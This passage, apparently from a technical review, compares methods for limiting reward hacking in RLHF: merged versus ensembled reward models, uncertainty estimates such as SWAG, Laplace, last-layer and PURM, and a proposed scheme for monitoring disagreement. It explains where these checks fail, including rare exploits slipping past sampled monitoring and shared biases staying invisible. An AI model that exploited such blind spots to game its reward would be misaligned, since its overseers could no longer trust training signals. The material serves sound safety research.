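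Adding one of the external models would create disagreement, because they scored the version without "AI" higher in most of the near-identical pairs. But the models might still agree on the policy's own responses. When the researchers used the external models alone for best-of-n sampling, the share of responses with "AI" still increased, because the responses that mentioned it were actually better. A biased and an unbiased reward model would both score those responses highly, for different reasons, so their agreement would not reveal the bias.

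The setup is artificial, because Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the policy to link the word to quality, but two further tests make the result harder to dismiss. They mixed ordinary preference data with pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned AI, and the bias grew even when these pairs made up just 5% of the data. They also used reward models trained on the biased preferences to train two language models that had no built-in link between the word and quality. The share of responses mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

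### The comparisons side by side

The table below adds the original WARM experiments and leaves out Google's use of averaged reward models in Gemma 3, because it includes no comparison with an alternative. Only three of the six papers include a conservative ensemble, and of those, only Wolf and colleagues compare the methods at equal KL.

| Paper | Reward models | Ways of combining them | Optimization and KL | How merging did |
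|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues | 2 in the ensemble, up to 10 merged | Mean, merging | Best-of-n up to 5.9 nats; REINFORCE with β from 0.001 to 0.01 | Better than the mean |
| Wolf and colleagues | Up to 4, from successive rounds | Mean, minimum, merging | PPO to beyond 200 nats, β = 0.0001 | About the same as the mean and the latest model alone |
| Miao and colleagues, energy-loss paper | 5 in the ensembles, 6 merged | Mean, minimum, variance penalty, merging | PPO without a KL penalty | Better than the mean, level with the conservative rules |
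| Miao and colleagues, InfoRM paper | Several | Mean, minimum, variance penalty, merging | PPO without a KL penalty | Worse than all three ensembles, usually better than one model |
| Fu and colleagues | Several | Merging only | PPO, one pass through the data | Prevented a collapse, but worse than rescaling one model's rewards |
| Hahm and colleagues | Several | Merging only | PPO with β = 0.001; best-of-16, about 1.8 nats | Did not stop a shared bias |

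## Ways to keep a disagreement estimate at lower cost

Several designs estimate uncertainty with much less computation than a full ensemble, and some have matched or beaten small ensembles when researchers optimized policies against them. Most need only one reward model, so a developer could in principle add them to a merged model. But they mostly estimate how unfamiliar a response is or how noisy its labels were, rather than how much separately trained models disagree about it.

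### Sampling models around the average

Merging keeps the members' average weights and discards their covariance C, which the formula gᵀCg needs. A method called SWAG keeps an approximation to both. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, designed it for a single training run. They continue training a finished network at a high constant learning rate, so that its weights move around a good region, and record the weights once per pass through the data. From these records they keep:

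- the average of each weight
- the variance of each weight on its own, written Σ_diag
- the last K deviations from the running average, as the columns of a matrix D, which show how the weights vary together

A new model is then a random draw:

average + (1/√2) × Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) × D z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are lists of standard normal random numbers. The spread of the drawn models' scores is the uncertainty estimate.

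SWAG has to store K + 2 sets of numbers, each as large as the model, although they can stay off the GPU. Drawing a model takes little compute, but each one must process the response separately. In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) drew 15 models per prediction, three times as many runs as a five-member ensemble needs.

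They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found that averaging the weights recorded during a run raised accuracy on all four but worsened the negative log-likelihood. On one set, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.2%, while calibration error rose from 9.1% to 14.9%. Sampling models around the same average kept the accuracy and cut the calibration error to 4.8%. But ensembles of separately fine-tuned models were consistently best at detecting unfamiliar questions, which is the ability that matters most against reward hacking. Neither paper tested reward models.

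A developer could apply the same idea to M merged reward models by storing each member's deviation from the average. This saves no storage, because M deviations take up as much space as M models, but it could save some computation. gᵀCg is the average of (gᵀδᵢ)², so for five models it takes one forward pass, one backward pass and five dot products, which add little computation. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about three forward passes, compared with five for the ensemble. Memory may be a bigger obstacle. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) found that calculating a separate gradient for each response over all of a reward model's parameters quickly exhausted memory, even for fairly small models.

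### Laplace approximations

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimate a covariance from one trained reward model. The Laplace approximation treats the plausible weights as a normal distribution centered on the trained ones, with covariance

Σ = (curvature of the training loss + λI)⁻¹

where λ sets how strongly the method assumes that weights are small. If changing a weight slightly would make the loss much worse, the data pins that weight down and its variance is small. The variance of a response's score is gᵀΣg. This looks like the earlier formula, but Σ comes from the curvature of one model's loss, not from differences between training runs.

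Yang and colleagues reduce the computation by applying this only to low-rank adapters (LoRA) on a frozen model. The developer stores an approximation to Σ for the adapter weights and computes one gradient with respect to those weights for each response.

They tested this with best-of-n sampling in a setup like that of Coste and colleagues, with n up to 12,500, a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold reward eventually fell when they used the single reward model's score alone, but subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation gave considerably better results. An ordinary ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved results further. The conclusion mentions a similar benefit in reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-n.

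The penalty for the combined version doesn't actually use disagreement. With M members whose own variances are Λ₁ to Λ_M, it is

(k/M²) × Σ Λᵢ

where k is the penalty strength. If five members each have a variance of 1, the penalty is 0.2k whether their scores are identical or ten points apart. A merged model could therefore use a similar penalty without losing anything that this version relies on. However, the Laplace approximation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the training loss, which may not be true after merging.

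*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach by proposing a reward model that infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations supplied when it runs.

### Several heads on one backbone

Giving one reward model several final layers, or heads, takes less memory and computation than training several full models. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three linear heads on a shared language model, each from a different random start, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Each extra head adds only a few thousand weights, and scoring a response takes little more computation than with one head.

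They trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies with PPO against reward models of the same size, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and three random seeds. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model did better than the single model and about as well as three separate reward models. It also needed only one pass through the preference data, while they trained each separate model for three passes.

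When reward heads share a backbone whose features are fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of each head's weights, so heads that train on the same data for long enough will agree wherever the data determines the answer. Their remaining disagreement should come mainly from features whose weights the comparisons don't determine. This disagreement is a reasonable warning about unfamiliar responses, but it can't reveal errors in the backbone.

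A developer could also merge several complete reward models, freeze the result and train new heads on top. Disagreement among the heads would measure uncertainty about how to use the merged features, but not how much the original models disagreed.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

If only the last layer is uncertain, a formula can replace the extra heads. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the list of features e that the last hidden layer produces for a response:

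uncertainty = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ eⱼeⱼᵀ

Here M is a matrix, not the number of members. The sum runs over every preferred and rejected response in the training data, b sets the scale, and λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible. Suppose there are two features, and M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with features (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of 0.1b, because the training data contains many similar responses, while one with features (0, 1) gets b.

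The developer stores only M⁻¹. For a Llama 7B model, which has 4,096 features, that is about 17 million numbers, or roughly 0.25% of the model's size. The formula adds almost no computation to scoring. The formula would work on a merged model if the developer still had the training data and ran the merged model over it once.

The formula can miss uncertainty about a feature that always appears equally in both responses of a pair. The labels give no information about that feature's value, but it still counts as familiar in M.

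The simplest use is to subtract the uncertainty from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues' main method, AdvPO, instead considers the policy's responses together. It looks for the plausible last-layer weights that make the policy look worst compared with a set of reference responses, such as ones that people wrote. If g is the difference between the two groups' average features, the total deduction is

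b × √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

One strange response barely changes g, but a consistent shift of the whole policy in an unfamiliar direction is costly.

During PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the uncertainty rose as the reward model's score moved away from the gold reward. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed this gap less closely, particularly on TL;DR, and using five of them did not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies using human preferences and compared the responses with a mix of GPT-4 and human judgments:

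| AdvPO compared with | Helpful and harmless: wins, losses | TL;DR: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one reward model | 31%, 20% | 75%, 18% |
| The same, with reference responses | 35.5%, 25% | 55%, 39% |
| Three 3B models, disagreement penalty | 43%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| Five LoRA adapters, disagreement penalty | 65.5%, 19% | 84%, 16% |

The reference responses explain much of the gain on TL;DR, because giving them to ordinary PPO cut AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16. The comparison with the three separate models also favors AdvPO because its reward model was more than twice as large as any of them.

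Ono and colleagues tested AdvPO independently. Their own method, SignCert-PO, is another way to use last-layer uncertainty and needs no training data. When training reinforces responses that score above their group's average, SignCert-PO calculates how much the last layer's weights would have to change to move a response to the other side of that average:

Δ = |score − group average| / (distance of the response's features from the group's average features)

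It then multiplies the response's effect on the policy by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses each score 0.5 above average, one with features at a distance of 1 and the other at a distance of 4. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.125, so if ε is 0.1, they keep 80% and 20% of their effect.

The table shows how often a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's response to a human-written one:

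| Reward | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Three smaller models, variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

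AdvPO beat the ensemble in four of the six settings, but each training step took about 45–53% longer than with one reward model, while the ensemble of small models added almost no time. SignCert-PO also added almost no time and did best of these four in five settings. It could be applied directly to a merged model with a linear head. SignCert-PO's main weakness is that it treats all directions of change in the last layer as equally likely, whether or not the training data covered them. It also failed to prevent collapse when the KL penalty was very weak.

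The ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four TL;DR settings, probably in part because its members were smaller. This result is better evidence about how much shrinking the members hurts performance than about how useful disagreement is.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network's error is larger on unusual responses, so they subtract it from the reward as a penalty. The extra computation per response is on the order of scoring it once more. In best-of-512 sampling on school math problems, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. But selecting responses by the penalty alone reached 80.3%, and did better than the combination on two harder sets of problems. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical responses, which would work poorly when the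 best answer is unusual.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM; Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) learns its uncertainty from the preference labels. One head predicts the mean reward μ and another predicts the reward's standard deviation s. The model calculates the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two responses as the average of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂².

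Training therefore widens the distributions where the model is often wrong. If the preferred response's mean is two points below the rejected response's, a model with no spread gives the correct label a probability of 12%. A standard deviation of 3 in z raises that probability to about 28%, which reduces the loss. When the model ranks a pair correctly by two points, the same spread lowers the probability from 88% to about 72%.

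For the penalty, Sun and colleagues don't use s directly. They measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using

overlap = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The method averages this over as many as a million recently scored responses and subtracts ten times the average from μ. It stores only two numbers for each response and runs one reward model.

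They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini compared its responses with GPT-4o's. Unlike the previous comparisons, this one included ensembles of five full-size reward models:

| Reward | Steps before the win rate peaked | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
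| Mean of five − 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| One model with several heads | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM did best on both measures and used a fifth of the ensembles' scoring computation. The multi-head baseline did badly, in contrast to Ahmed and colleagues' result, but it was trained differently and combined its heads by a different rule. Sun and colleagues give no ranges across training runs for these figures, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

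It is also unclear why the penalty works, because overlap can fall when a response's reward is extreme. Suppose every stored response has a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points, while one with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.14 and loses only 1.4 points. The penalty increases the second response's lead from 4 points to more than 12, so it would reward an exploit that raised the mean without raising the standard deviation. The overlap also compares responses to different prompts, so the arbitrary constants in reward scores can change it. Even so, penalizing s directly worked less well in Sun and colleagues' tests.

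### Pairing a merged model with a second model

In an Asymmetric Duo, Zhou and colleagues combine the logits of a large and a small image classifier as

T_large × (large model's logits) + T_small × (small model's logits)

and choose the two weights to minimize the loss on validation data. The weights matter because a plain average can be worse than the large model alone. With learned weights, even a small model with a tenth of the large one's size and 80% of its accuracy helped. In one test, Zhou and colleagues kept the large model's answers and used the pair only to estimate confidence, which still separated right answers from wrong ones better. Pairing also improved a model soup.

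A small second reward model can come from a different pretraining run, which simple merging does not allow. But the results above with small reward models are discouraging, since a small model may disagree simply because it is less accurate.

The second model could instead be one of the members that went into the merge. This would double the cost of scoring, while a small partner would add 10–20%. Suppose that the merged score equals the mean of five members on a common scale, and that one member overrates a response by s points:

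| Member that the developer keeps | Merged model's error | Kept member's error | Difference | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that makes the error | 0.2s | s | 0.8s | 0.2s |
| One of the other four | 0.2s | 0 | 0.2s | 0 |

The standard deviation of all five scores is 0.4s, so the difference between the two models' scores estimates it only roughly. Taking the lower of the two scores would block errors from the other four members. The policy would still gain from the kept member's errors, which optimization would tend to find. Choosing a different member at random for each response would reduce the average gain from any one member's error to 0.04s, but the developer would have to keep all five available.

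### Checking the stored members on a sample

Another option is to train the policy on the merged score and use the original members only for monitoring. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this design, so it remains a proposal. It could work as follows:

1. Center the members' scores, merge the models and store the originals.
2. Run the members on responses from the starting policy and record their average disagreement.
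3. Optimize the policy against the merged score.
4. At each step, choose 5% of the policy's responses at random and score them with all five members.
5. If disagreement rises well above its starting level, pause and ask people to rate some of the responses. If quality has fallen, return to an earlier version of the policy or strengthen the KL penalty.

For every 1,000 responses, the merged model runs 1,000 times and the five members run 50 times each, which makes 1,250 runs. A full ensemble would need 5,000. The monitoring therefore adds 25% to the cost of using the merged model alone, and the total is 75% below the cost of the ensemble. In general, checking a fraction f of the responses with M members costs 1 + fM runs per response:

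| Share of responses checked, five members | Runs per response |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.05 |
| 5% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |

The developer can save the sampled responses and load one member at a time, so memory only has to hold one extra model.

A 5% sample of responses should be enough to detect a broad change. If the policy generates 512 responses per step, the sample contains about 26. If the standard deviation of disagreement across responses is about equal to its mean, the estimate has a typical error of 20% for one step and about 6% over ten steps. The 2.5-fold growth in variance that Coste and colleagues saw would be easy to detect.

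Rare exploits are harder to catch. If ten responses use an exploit, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of them, and a 95% chance of catching at least one requires 59 such responses. This delay may be acceptable in reinforcement learning, where an exploit that raises reward tends to spread, but not in best-of-n sampling, where one bad response can be selected. There, the developer could run the members on the 50 responses that the merged model scores highest out of 1,000, and choose the one whose lowest member score is highest. This also takes 1,250 runs.

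The advantage of monitoring disagreement instead of penalizing it is that the reward doesn't include disagreement, so training doesn't directly push the policy toward responses the members agree on. But monitoring can only warn the developer, and some warnings will be about responses that are unfamiliar but good.

In the closest precedent, Miao and colleagues used the reward-hacking detector from their InfoRM work to decide when to stop training. With a policy based on Llama 2 7B, this substantially improved on the standard reward model and also beat adding a KL penalty. Their detector examines internal representations, so the result supports monitoring in general but doesn't show that disagreement among stored ensemble members would be a good enough signal.

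### Why shared errors stay hidden

All these methods estimate what the training data leaves uncertain, so they can't detect when the data itself is misleading. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the preference labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half of the labels were wrong, then fell because the model was becoming confident in the reversed preferences.

The same problem affects the other designs. If the comparisons consistently favor long answers, the loss curves sharply in that direction, and a Laplace approximation assigns low uncertainty to the preference for length. The last-layer formula contains no labels, so reversing every label leaves M unchanged if the features stay the same. Separate heads and stored members learn the same preference from the same data, so they agree about it.

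Measures of unfamiliarity can still limit the damage in some cases. If a policy's answers become much longer than any in the training data, their features may be unusual enough to incur a penalty, even though five reward models all score them highly. But the penalty would apply equally to a long answer that deserved its score, and it would not affect answers still within the normal length range.
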